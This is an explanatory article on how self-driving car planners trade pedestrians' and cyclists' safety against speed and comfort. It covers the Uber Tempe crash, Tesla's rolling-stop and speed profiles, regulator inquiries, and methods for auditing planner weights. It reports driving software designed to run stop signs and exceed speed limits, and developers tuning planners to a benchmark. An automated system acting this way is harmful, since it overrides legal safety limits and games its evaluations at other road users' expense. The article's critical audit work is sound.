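On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated the crash, published the rules that the software followed in an emergency.

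The software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³, meaning a faster build-up of braking. It then went through these steps:

1. For one second it held back from braking, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The NTSB calls this action suppression. The operator got no warning that it had begun.
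2. If the danger remained and braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits couldn't prevent the collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. It didn't brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

The car's sensors had picked up the woman well before any of this began.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did |
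|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classified her as an unknown object and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Predicted a bicycle in the car's path and began the one-second suppression |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Ended the suppression, sounded the alert and began to slow gradually |
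| 0 | 39 mph | Hit her |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was moving across the road. It also couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block. Until the last two seconds, the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, so even a very large weight on her safety would have made no difference during that time.

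The braking limits mattered in the last 1.2 seconds. The recorded speeds imply that the car was then about 22 metres from the woman, and stopping in that distance takes a steady deceleration of about 8.4 m/s². Police tests found that the car could average about 9.0 m/s² on that road, but the software allowed only 7. Braking at 7 m/s² for the whole distance would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. The jerk limit of 5 m/s³ ruled that out, because braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². Even without the one-second delay, a car that kept to both limits would have hit her at more than 30 mph. Planners usually limit jerk for comfort, but here the limit mattered about as much as the delay.

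Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the suppression because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. A needless hard stop jolts the people inside and may cause a driver behind to run into the car. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false and clear up within a second. The suppression then prevents 999 needless hard stops, but it also delays braking by a second for one person in real danger. The people in the car and behind it get most of the benefit, while the person endangered by the delay is often a pedestrian or cyclist.

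Streetsblog (2018) relayed a claim from two anonymous sources at Uber that the company had tuned its emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. It also cited the journalist Timothy Lee, who explained that cautious software brakes unnecessarily more often, making the ride safer but less comfortable. The evidence for a comfort motive is weaker than the evidence about false alarms, which came from Uber itself.

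The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression might be technically reasonable. It objected more strongly to the rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, and concluded that this rule had made testing on public roads more dangerous. The risk of false alarms is a weak justification for the rule, because by then the software had already checked the hazard for a second. Like the fixed collision penalties in many reward functions, the rule did not account for the benefit of hitting someone at a lower speed.

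Uber relied on the operator to cover these gaps. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. It had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. When the British testing organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash with a standard Volvo of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

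After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. It also phased out the suppression and let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact. Each change shifted the balance between needless braking and danger to people outside the car, and none required a theory of how to value a pedestrian's life.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Uber's rules came to light after a death, but Tesla had to describe one of its rules before anyone had reported a crash. It did so in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a recall notice it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The notice concerned Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. In October 2020, Tesla had added a "rolling stop" function, which let a car drive at up to 5.6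 mph, without stopping, through a junction with stop signs on every approach.

The car could do this only if the driver had enabled the function in a profile setting and the car was travelling below 5.6 mph. The car also had to have enough visibility and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car made a full stop.

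These rolling-stop conditions required the car to stop only when it detected somebody to stop for, although the law required it to stop regardless. This removed part of the protection a stop sign gives, because a full stop gives a car more time to notice people it has not yet detected, such as a child behind a parked van. The detectors described earlier missed children more often than adults, so such a rule would probably protect children less.

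Rolling through at 5.6 mph saves the passenger only about 1.3 seconds compared with stopping and immediately setting off again, if the car brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s². At the US Department of Transportation's rate, saving one person 1.3 seconds justifies a risk of death of about 1 in 2 billion. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths linked to the function. But its cars would have had to make about 6 billion rolling stops without a death to show with 95% confidence that the risk per stop was no higher than 1 in 2 billion.

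Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then decided to disable the function in all 53,822 affected cars through a software update. Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD in February 2023, and the notice again listed failing to stop completely at stop signs. It also listed driving straight on from turn-only lanes and not always following speed limits.

### Letting the driver choose the trade-off

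Whether the car made rolling stops depended partly on the driver's chosen profile. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*, an early version of FSD offered Chill, Average and Assertive profiles, and the last two permitted rolling stops. An older owner's manual page, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists Chill, Standard and Hurry, and a separate setting for the percentage by which the car may exceed the speed limit.

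In 2025 Tesla removed the separate speed setting and expanded the profiles to five. The newer manual page, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes them roughly as follows:

| Profile | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Sloth (default) | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and changes lanes very little |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and follows the flow of traffic |
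| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

These descriptions give drivers an idea of what they gain from a faster profile, but not of how much danger it adds or for whom. According to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, a more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed. The car also keeps the selected profile for later trips, so a driver who picks Hurry when late for work will still be using it the next day unless they change it.

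Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* cites reports of Teslas on FSD driving at least 15 mph over the limit and failing to stop at stop signs. On a road with a 30 mph limit, driving at 45 mph saves 40 seconds per mile. Suppose a child steps out just far enough ahead that a car going 30 mph can brake hard and stop in time. A car going 45 mph that brakes equally hard from the same point will still be going about 34 mph when it reaches the child.

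A car may run a stop sign because it missed the sign, because its training data contained drivers who did the same, or because its designers allowed it, and an observer on the street can't tell which. Jalopnik goes further than the evidence when it concludes that FSD breaks the law deliberately because Tesla's cameras can read the signs. The recall notice is much better evidence of a design choice, since Tesla itself listed the conditions.

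A profile's name also doesn't determine how much risk the car takes. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026) ("Tesla confirms it won't restore the user-set top speed in FSD, upsetting owners") that the profiles change between software updates, sometimes considerably. Some owners complain that Standard is too fast, while others say Mad Max drives below the limit. Many want to choose the driving style and the top speed separately. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has ruled out bringing back the speed setting, which he considers a design mistake. He says the company is trying to match FSD to drivers' preferences. In Australia, The Driven found only four profiles in the June 2026 version, without Mad Max.

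Matching the driver's preferences may make the ride more pleasant, but it also affects other people. A driver who selects the Mad Max setting saves time and accepts some extra risk, along with any speeding fines. A cyclist on the same road also faces extra risk, but saves no time and can't change the setting or see which one is in use. Two identical cars may also drive differently around the same cyclist because one owner is more impatient.

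In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max setting. According to Claims Journal (2025), the agency added that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle". This makes the driver responsible for obeying the speed limit, but it doesn't address whether a company should offer a setting that makes speeding more likely, or how much extra danger such a setting may create for other people.

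### What a regulator can demand

The same month, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD, such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. It covered about 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, which involved 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths.

In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which shows how much more a regulator can demand than a member of the public. For each incident with an alleged crash, NHTSA asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including how the software classified the signals and signs, what movement it planned, what it displayed to the driver and how the driver responded. Tesla also had to give its reasons for every relevant software change and its assessment of the effect on safety. Records like these could show whether a car failed to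 detect a red light or detected it and planned to go anyway.

But the request focused on signals, lanes and warnings to drivers, and its list of violations didn't include speeding. NHTSA also asked for a table with 33 facts about each incident, including the software version and whether the owner had bought FSD or was using a free trial, but not the selected speed profile. The agency would need other records, such as the cars' data logs, to find out whether violations were more common in Hurry and Mad Max than in Chill.

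Outsiders may see even less of what a company provides. In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) reported on a Tesla that had crossed a highway median and killed a man. Tesla's data confirmed that its driver-assistance system was engaged, but the data were redacted. Confirmation that the system was engaged doesn't show which trajectories it considered or how it scored them.

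The regulator's point about the human behind the wheel is harder to apply to Tesla's Robotaxis, whose customers are passengers. In September 2026, a petitioner alleged that these cars exceed the speed limit in active school zones and sent NHTSA links to three videos. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that the agency began reviewing the petition on 9 October, and that the review covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles with no reported crashes. A lower limit near a school takes a little of everyone's time to make children safer, so a planner that exceeded it would override a trade-off that a public authority had already made.

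### Do these cars choose victims?

People in the industry often reject the idea that driverless cars make moral choices. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as a Google project, calls the trolley problem a myth. He says that in theory a self-driving car should never get into a situation where it can't prevent the accident. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* collects similar remarks. The Google engineer Andrew Chatham said that his team's cars had never had to pick between a baby stroller and a grandmother. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that driverless cars won't face such questions because human drivers never do.

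A car that slows down early will rarely have to choose whom to hit. The Tempe crash involved no such choice, and Uber's software never compared the woman's life with anyone else's.

Even so, Twohig's claim depends on the car detecting danger in time and on other people behaving within the limits its designers assumed. In Tempe, the software did not identify the danger until its own limits on braking had made the collision unavoidable. That car was experimental, but commercial cars have also hit people. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) mentions a Waymo vehicle that struck a child in January 2026.

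Chatham's experience is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If a company's cars have driven 3 million miles without meeting a forced dilemma, the true rate could still be as high as one per million miles, at 95% confidence. Freewheeling cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so even one case per 12 billion miles would produce about 1,000 a year.

The article's better argument is that choices between harms range from the far-fetched to the ordinary. Its author recalls that one winter night his father hit a rabbit on an icy road rather than brake and risk a skid. The choice would be much harder with a pedestrian in place of the rabbit, but its structure would be the same. In the cyclist case, which is more ordinary still, the car trades some of the cyclist's safety for the passenger's time even if nobody gets hurt.

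The two Google patents described earlier, on lane position and on moving over for a better view, cover this kind of choice. They are consistent with Chatham's remark, because a car can routinely weigh small risks to different people without ever having to choose between the stroller and the grandmother. But patents are only weak evidence of what a company's cars do, because a company can patent a method it never uses.

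In 2016, according to Freewheeling, a Mercedes-Benz executive said that the company's cars would put their passengers' lives ahead of other road users' in such dilemmas. After a backlash, the company withdrew the statement within about a week. The retraction gave outsiders no way to check how its cars would weigh a passenger's risk against a pedestrian's. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whom the article quotes, explains that companies prefer silence because people will accuse them of devaluing everyone else if they protect passengers first, and of being willing to kill their own customers if they minimise total harm.

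### What Waymo's crash record can reveal

Companies can instead point to their results. *3,1 fois moins d'accidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the US insurance industry's road-safety institute found Waymo's taxis had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. Defant argues that human drivers are the right comparison, since 39,254 people died on US roads in 2024. A 68% reduction in crashes matters far more to most people than the exact values of a planner's weights, but a single figure for all crashes can't show who became safer.

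Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance, and two driverless fleets each have 32 over the same distance.

| Crashes involving | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles only | 85 | 27 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Cyclists | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 32 | 32 |

Both fleets have 68% fewer crashes, but Fleet B hits 40% more cyclists than human drivers do. A total crash count also gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a death. Reporting separate injury rates for passengers, people in other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists would solve much of this problem, as long as the human drivers in the comparison used similar roads at similar times.

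Deaths are too rare for a small fleet to measure their rate. Defant gives a US rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with that rate would have about a 30% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than the US rate, and far more to show the same for cyclist deaths alone.

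Crash totals also miss dangerous behaviour that usually causes no harm. Defant's list of incidents that made headlines includes a self-driving vehicle passing a stopped school bus. The rule against this exists because a child might step out, but if none does, the violation adds nothing to the crash totals.

Besides counting crashes, Waymo judges its taxis by comparing their reactions with those of ReD, a computer model of a careful human driver described in *Waymo invente un “conducteur humain virtuel” pour tester ses voitures autonomes* (Servan, 2026). This can help engineers find cases in which a careful person would have avoided a collision and the taxi didn't. But somebody also has to make a value choice about how careful the model is, for instance how early it slows down near a child.

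Even complete injury figures for each group wouldn't reveal a planner's weights, because injuries depend on both the car's skill and its priorities. A fleet could pass cyclists dangerously close three times as often as human drivers do, but react so quickly that each close pass is only a tenth as likely to end in a collision. It would hit 70% fewer cyclists. If it passed closely only as often as human drivers do, it would hit 90% fewer. Cyclists would be safer than they are around human drivers, but the company would have used part of its technical advantage to save its passengers time. To detect that, an observer would need to know how often the cars pass cyclists closely and how long they wait behind them.

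## Measuring a planner's hidden trade-offs

Counting close passes shows how a fleet drives but not why. A car may pass a cyclist closely because its planner gives the cyclist's safety a low weight or because it underestimates the danger. Auditors with the planner's code can tell these causes apart. If they have only a simulator, they can change the traffic around the car and watch how it responds. If they have only recordings, they have to infer the cause from how the car drove.

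### Listing the weights and limits

An auditor with the code can begin with an inventory:

1. List every weight, threshold and hard constraint, with its unit and the developers' reason for it.
2. Add settings that act like weights, such as the planning horizon and the length of a time step.
3. Calculate how much of one outcome offsets a unit of another in an ordinary situation, such as passing a cyclist.
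4. Note every outcome that has no term and every outcome that has two.

The result is a table of exchange rates that outsiders can dispute. The eight checks Knox and colleagues devised for reward functions can help here. Besides the checks described earlier, they include looking for loopholes that a car has learned to exploit. Knox and colleagues also treat an incomplete description, such as one that omits the length of a time step, as a sign that the designers may not have thought the problem through.

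*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) gives enough detail to list some of the trade-offs in CLRE, software that adjusts a learned planner's trajectories. CLRE gives progress a weight of 1.0 per metre. It penalises entering an outer zone around another road user with a weight of 1.6, and entering a smaller inner zone with a weight of 25. The developers warn that these weights aren't directly comparable because the terms have different scales.

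An exchange rate makes them comparable. For a cyclist 60 cm wide, the outer zone begins when the centre of the car is about 2.0 metres from the centre of the cyclist. Suppose the car drives alongside for one second, or four time steps, at 1.8 metres. Ignoring some smoothing in the formula, the penalty is

4 × 1.6 × (1 − 1.8/2.0) = 0.64

If nothing else changes, 64 cm of extra progress therefore offsets 20 cm less room for the cyclist in CLRE. At 10 m/s, covering 64 cm takes 0.06 seconds. CLRE also multiplies the penalty by the predictor's confidence in the cyclist's most likely path. At 50% confidence, 32 cm of progress would offset the same loss of room, so the penalty protects people less when their movements are hard to predict.

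CLRE also has a hard limit that rejects any trajectory that comes within 5 cm of another road user's predicted position. It checks only the most likely path for each road user, a decision about risk that appears in neither the weights nor the 5 cm limit. When the developers tried checking every path with a probability of at least 10%, the share of planning moments with no acceptable trajectory rose from 11.2% to 22.6%, and they kept the single path.

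Exchange rates are easier to calculate when all terms use the same scale. *Mosaic* (2026) describes a planner that scores time to collision, progress and comfort from 0 to 1, with weights of 7, 5 and 2, so a fall of 0.5 in the time-to-collision score is offset by a rise of 0.7 in the progress score. Limits may also need to be converted into the risks they permit. In an example from *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, a limit of zero on the 99.9% value at risk still permits a collision probability of up to 1 in 1,000.

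An inventory of a planner's weights can go out of date if they change during a drive. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, the language model that resets the weights must first write a paragraph describing the target behaviour and how the cost terms should produce it. An auditor would need that paragraph and the old and new weights, because the explanation for the user omits the weights.

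### Changing one weight at a time

A large weight may still have little effect on the driving. In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor runs the planner on a set of scenarios, changes one weight, runs it again and records what changed and for whom.

In *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* (2019), Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues multiplied each of the six weights in an industrial partner's planner by seven factors from 0 to 10 and ran the 42 versions in ten scenarios. Changing the penalty for speeding altered the car's path in only one scenario, where two road users crossed close in front of the car, and only when the researchers removed the penalty completely. Changing the penalty for strong sideways acceleration altered the path in eight scenarios. When the car drove straight with one oncoming vehicle in another lane, none of the changes made a difference.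 A weight that seems irrelevant may therefore matter in a situation the auditor didn't test.

In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, the developers varied six weights from half to one and a half times their normal values across 41,858 planning moments. Halving the weight on progress changed the chosen trajectory in 31% of those moments, and halving the weight on following the learned planner's path changed it in 21%. Varying the other four weights changed it in fewer than 10%.

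Such percentages can mislead, because many changes are trivial. When the developers doubled the computing effort without changing the weights, CLRE chose a different trajectory in 52% of moments, but the first point it steered towards typically moved by only 14 mm. A weight that changes only one choice in 1,000 may still matter a great deal if that choice prevents a collision. An auditor should therefore measure the changes in risk and delay as well as the number of changed choices.

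Removing a whole term or limit gives clearer results. The developers tested this on 36 simulated routes:

| Version of CLRE | Routes completed | Collisions | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22 | 10 | 3.18 |
| Without the progress term | 15 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Without the 5 cm limit | 20 | 17 | 5.40 |

With the progress term, the car completed seven more routes and had eight more collisions. The developers caution that the term may not have caused all eight, because a car that stalls may never reach the dangerous part of a route. The 5 cm limit prevented collisions, and the car drove nearly the same distance with or without it.

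### Options that are worse for someone and better for nobody

Some choices are bad under any reasonable weights. To find them, an auditor needs a log of every trajectory the planner considered, with each person's risk, delay and discomfort. The auditor then checks whether the chosen trajectory was "dominated", meaning that another trajectory available at the same moment was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

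A planner that minimises a weighted sum, with a positive weight on every logged outcome, chooses a dominated trajectory only if its search misses the best one. A dominated choice therefore suggests a fault, such as a missing term for some outcome or a term that rewards levelling down. But avoiding dominated choices doesn't show that a planner's trade-offs are reasonable. Waiting behind the cyclist forever is undominated because it carries the least risk, and a reckless pass is undominated if it saves the most time.

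Planners can also make this comparison themselves. When rules conflict, the planner in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) scores each way of relaxing them against a list of consequences and looks for options that can't be improved on one consequence without getting worse on another.

Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, applied a similar test to recordings of automated vehicles in Washington, D.C. They scored each moment on safety, efficiency and smoothness, and found that only 43 moments, or 0.23%, were undominated. The test compared moments from different situations, so a car in dense traffic could lose to one on a clear road even if it had no better option. The low percentage therefore doesn't mean that the cars chose badly the rest of the time.

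### Swapping road users in a simulator

An auditor can run a swap test without access to the planner's code, but needs a simulator that runs the planner. The auditor runs a scene twice, changing one thing the second time, such as replacing a car with a cyclist, exchanging two people's positions or adding a bystander. The result is the difference between the two runs in speed, the room left for others or waiting time.

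The following example uses invented numbers. An automated car comes up behind a small car and, in a second version, behind a cyclist travelling at the same speed. In each version, the auditor gradually increases the delay from staying behind and records the delay at which the automated car starts to pass.

| Invented result | Small car ahead | Cyclist ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision during the pass | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
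| Harm to the other person | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Longest delay before the planner passes | 2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Delay accepted per unit of harm avoided | 4 million seconds | 800,000 seconds |

The planner accepts only a fifth as much delay to avoid each unit of harm to the cyclist. The automated car looks more considerate of the cyclist because it waits twice as long, but a collision would harm the cyclist ten times as much. To treat the two alike, it would have to wait up to 20 seconds behind the cyclist. This conclusion depends on the auditor's harm model. If the harm to the cyclist were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the planner would accept the same delay per unit of harm in both cases.

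Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, turned swap tests into formal rules. One rule requires the car to drive identically in two scenes that differ only in a protected attribute, such as a pedestrian's age or sex. They tested the driving software built into VTD, a commercial simulator, with the car travelling too fast to stop. When an adult was straight ahead and a child was in the left lane, the car tended to hit the child. In another scene, it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar. They don't report how often each outcome occurred.

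A car that always steers left would hit whoever stands there, so the first result doesn't show that the software valued the adult more. Swapping the adult and the child would show whether it did. The rule is also debatable, since a car that slows down more for children than for adults would break it.

Adding a road user to a test scenario shows whether the planner responds to that person at all. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes rules for such tests, for example that a car should slow down when a pedestrian appears at the roadside. These rules give the direction of the change but not its size, so a car that slows from 50 to 49.9 km/h passes.

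Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, measured how much Autoware's planner responds to other vehicles. They added one vehicle at a time to an empty scene and calculated how far the car's planned positions for the next five seconds shifted. A vehicle turning across the car's path shifted them by 6.1 metres on average, while one that stopped to give way had no effect.

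Auditors add vehicles to an empty scene because removing them from a full one can mislead. Suppose a car waits to turn left while two vehicles approach. If the auditor removes either vehicle, the car still waits for the other, so neither seems to matter. Adding each to an empty scene shows that either one alone makes the car wait. But this method misses dilemmas that arise only when several road users are present, such as having to move closer to either a cyclist or a truck.

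The auditor can also log risk separately for the car's occupants, people in other vehicles and vulnerable road users. Tolksdorf and colleagues recorded the risk costs from every perspective in each run, even when the planner was minimising only its own. An audit needs a risk model separate from the planner's, because the planner's estimates contain the same errors that affect its driving.

### Inferring weights from recorded driving

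With only recordings, an auditor can use inverse optimisation, which searches for a cost function that would make the observed driving the best choice. Inverse reinforcement learning does the same for a reward function. The auditor first decides which terms the function contains, and then generates the trajectories that the car could have taken at each moment. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives a standard formula for the probability of choosing trajectory i:

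P(i) = e^(−cᵢ) / (e^(−c₁) + e^(−c₂) + … + e^(−cₙ))

Each c is a trajectory's weighted cost, so trajectories with lower costs are more probable. A computer then finds the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

This works even for a neural network that has no explicit trade-off weights. In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021), researchers fitted four weights to the runs of a learned collision-avoidance planner. The weights were 4.19 for control effort, 1.21 for distance from the goal, and 0.37 and 0.35 for two terms measuring closeness to another moving object. The high weight for control effort matched the planner's tendency to hold its course and speed. But the researchers chose the four terms, so the weights summarise how the planner moved in those runs and may not reflect how it computes its decisions.

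Many weights can fit the same driving. Suppose a car waits 8 seconds behind a cyclist when passing carries a 5 in a million risk of harm, but passes to save 8 seconds when the risk is 1 in a million. Any exchange rate between 1.6 million and 8 million seconds per unit of harm is consistent with both choices. More recordings narrow this range only if they include risks between 1 and 5 in a million.

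Recordings alone also can't distinguish a planner that underestimates risk from one that gives it less weight, because halving every risk estimate and doubling the risk weight leaves a planner's choices unchanged. The form of the cost function is ambiguous too. In an example from *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025), the cost of an action of size a is either a² or a⁴, and the best action is zero in both cases.

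Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit the data equally well, even when the data is unlimited. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) proves a similar result for a standard class of control problems with quadratic costs. When a system has fewer controls than state variables, the cost weights can change without affecting the best motion, so an auditor has to add assumptions to recover them.

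*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) shows how these difficulties arise in practice. It uses 409 minutes of recordings of ten pairs of people driving small electric vehicles side by side along a corridor while talking. On pairs left out of the fitting, the fitted weights ranked the driver's actual choice above about 90% of the alternatives. But the fitted weights made a typical recorded choice only about one and a half times as probable as equal weights did, so a considerable range of other weights is also compatible with the recordings.

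The recordings also reflected the drivers' circumstances, not only their preferences. A speed limiter capped the vehicles at 1.24 m/s, so the drivers' preferred speed could not be determined. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns of this problem in general: analysts who leave out a constraint can mistake its effects for preferences when they infer a reward. The drivers also alternated between two formations, with typical sideways distances of 0.65 and 1.41 metres. The cost function allowed only one preferred distance, and the resulting planner kept about 1.16 metres, between the two. Morales and Ferreri later changed several fitted weights because fitting to single moments can't detect problems that build up over a run, such as a vehicle spinning in place.

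Simply comparing recordings can still be useful. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) found that Waymo's cars crossed junctions without traffic lights at speeds similar to or higher than human drivers', while Lyft's drove more cautiously. The comparison can't show which settings caused the difference. Such findings also age quickly. According to *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025), the trajectories in that dataset mostly reflect software from before 2021.

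### Scoring trajectories by people's reasons

An auditor can also score a planned trajectory by how well it serves the people it affects, without knowing the planner's weights. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, propose this score:

S = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

Each F is the trajectory's average score, from 0 to 1, for one person's reason. In the test, a policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver wants to save time, and a cyclist wants enough room and doesn't want a car following closely for long. The w's are the weights on the three people, and B is a "balance" factor that falls as the weights become less equal and reaches zero if anyone's weight is zero.

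The scene resembles the double-yellow-line case described earlier and is based on a real drive in which a Tesla stayed behind the cyclist. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h with no oncoming traffic. Once the car's score drops below 0.7, the system compares four options: passing with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. A companion paper, *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), describes how such reasons can make a planner look for a new path.

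With equal weights, passing with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving more weight to the cyclist favoured passing with the large gap, and giving more weight to the policymaker favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which option scored highest.

The formulas help explain why the closest pass won. Each metre of clearance below a set threshold cuts the cyclist's score at that moment by 18%, and each second of waiting beyond a set threshold cuts the driver's by the same percentage. The scores are then averaged over the whole trajectory, so if the car is one metre too close for one second out of ten, the cyclist's average falls by less than 2%. The formulas include neither the chance of a collision nor the harm it would cause, so a high score doesn't mean that the pass is safe.

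The balance factor also protects people less than its name suggests. For any fixed set of weights, it multiplies all four scores by the same number, so it can't change which trajectory scores highest. If the cyclist had a weight of 1%, all the scores would be very low, but the other two people's reasons would still largely determine the ranking.

Suryana and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the method when approving vehicles, without seeing proprietary code. The method can also start from the trajectory a car took and find which weights would lead to it. The researchers acknowledge that their formulas may misrepresent people's reasons. For example, the policymaker's score falls gradually as the car leaves its lane, while a police officer may see only a broken rule.

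*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) presents AXIS, which helps a language model explain a vehicle's behaviour by simulating how events could have gone differently. A different language model compared each explanation with an expert's account and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. The researchers also tested whether the explanation helped that model predict the vehicle's goal and next action. An auditor would learn more from the prediction test, because an explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong.

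### Limits and developers' replies

Rare collisions are hard to measure directly in an audit. Suppose a car hits cyclists in 2 of every 100,000 passes and other cars in 1 of every 100,000. An auditor would need more than 2 million simulated passes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Estimating risk from the car's movements takes far fewer runs, but the estimate depends on the risk model.

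Simulated road users often follow fixed paths, as they did in the tests by Laurent and colleagues, so a planner could look safer or more dangerous in the simulator than it is on the road.

Trade secrets limit the methods that need a planner's code. Laurent and colleagues had access to the industrial planner and describe what each of its six weights does, but they don't publish the values. Readers can learn which weights affected the path, but they can't calculate how much of one goal the planner gives up for another.

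Developers can also tune a planner to a published test. *Mosaic*'s planner chooses trajectories using a score based on the metrics of nuPlan, a driving benchmark. This is reasonable, but it makes a good nuPlan result weaker evidence of good driving in general. If an audit measured only how much room cars leave cyclists, a developer could improve that figure while neglecting wheelchair users. Auditors can make this harder by keeping some scenarios secret and changing them regularly.

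Developers may object that a planner's weights reveal little about its safety, which comes from hard rules. Morales and Ferreri's vehicles have rules "which no weight can trade away". One rule permits a movement only if the vehicle could still brake without hitting anything. CLRE's results support this objection, since removing its 5 cm limit raised collisions per kilometre by 70%. But hard rules also involve choices, such as which predicted paths to check, so an audit has to cover the rules too.

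Another reply is that a vehicle that accepts no risk can't move. An expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) also warned that overly cautious driving could disrupt traffic and frustrate other drivers. These are good answers to the objection that planners shouldn't trade danger against delay at all, but they don't justify any particular exchange rate between the two, or a lower rate for cyclists than for people in cars.

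## How people want risk to be shared, and how that could set the weights

An audit can show that a planner accepts less delay to protect a cyclist than to protect a driver from the same amount of harm, but not how much delay it should accept in either case. One proposal is to ask the people who share the road. Researchers began in 2015 with dilemmas in which somebody was certain to die. They later asked about choices involving small chances of a crash, which are closer to the ones a planner makes.

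### Cars people approve of and cars they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of US residents recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In one survey, 182 people considered a car that had to either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its only passenger, and 76% thought the sacrifice was more moral. In another, with 451 people, average approval of the sacrifice was 23% when it would save one pedestrian, but support was strong when it would save five. The typical respondent therefore valued a passenger's life more than one pedestrian's but less than about five pedestrians' lives.

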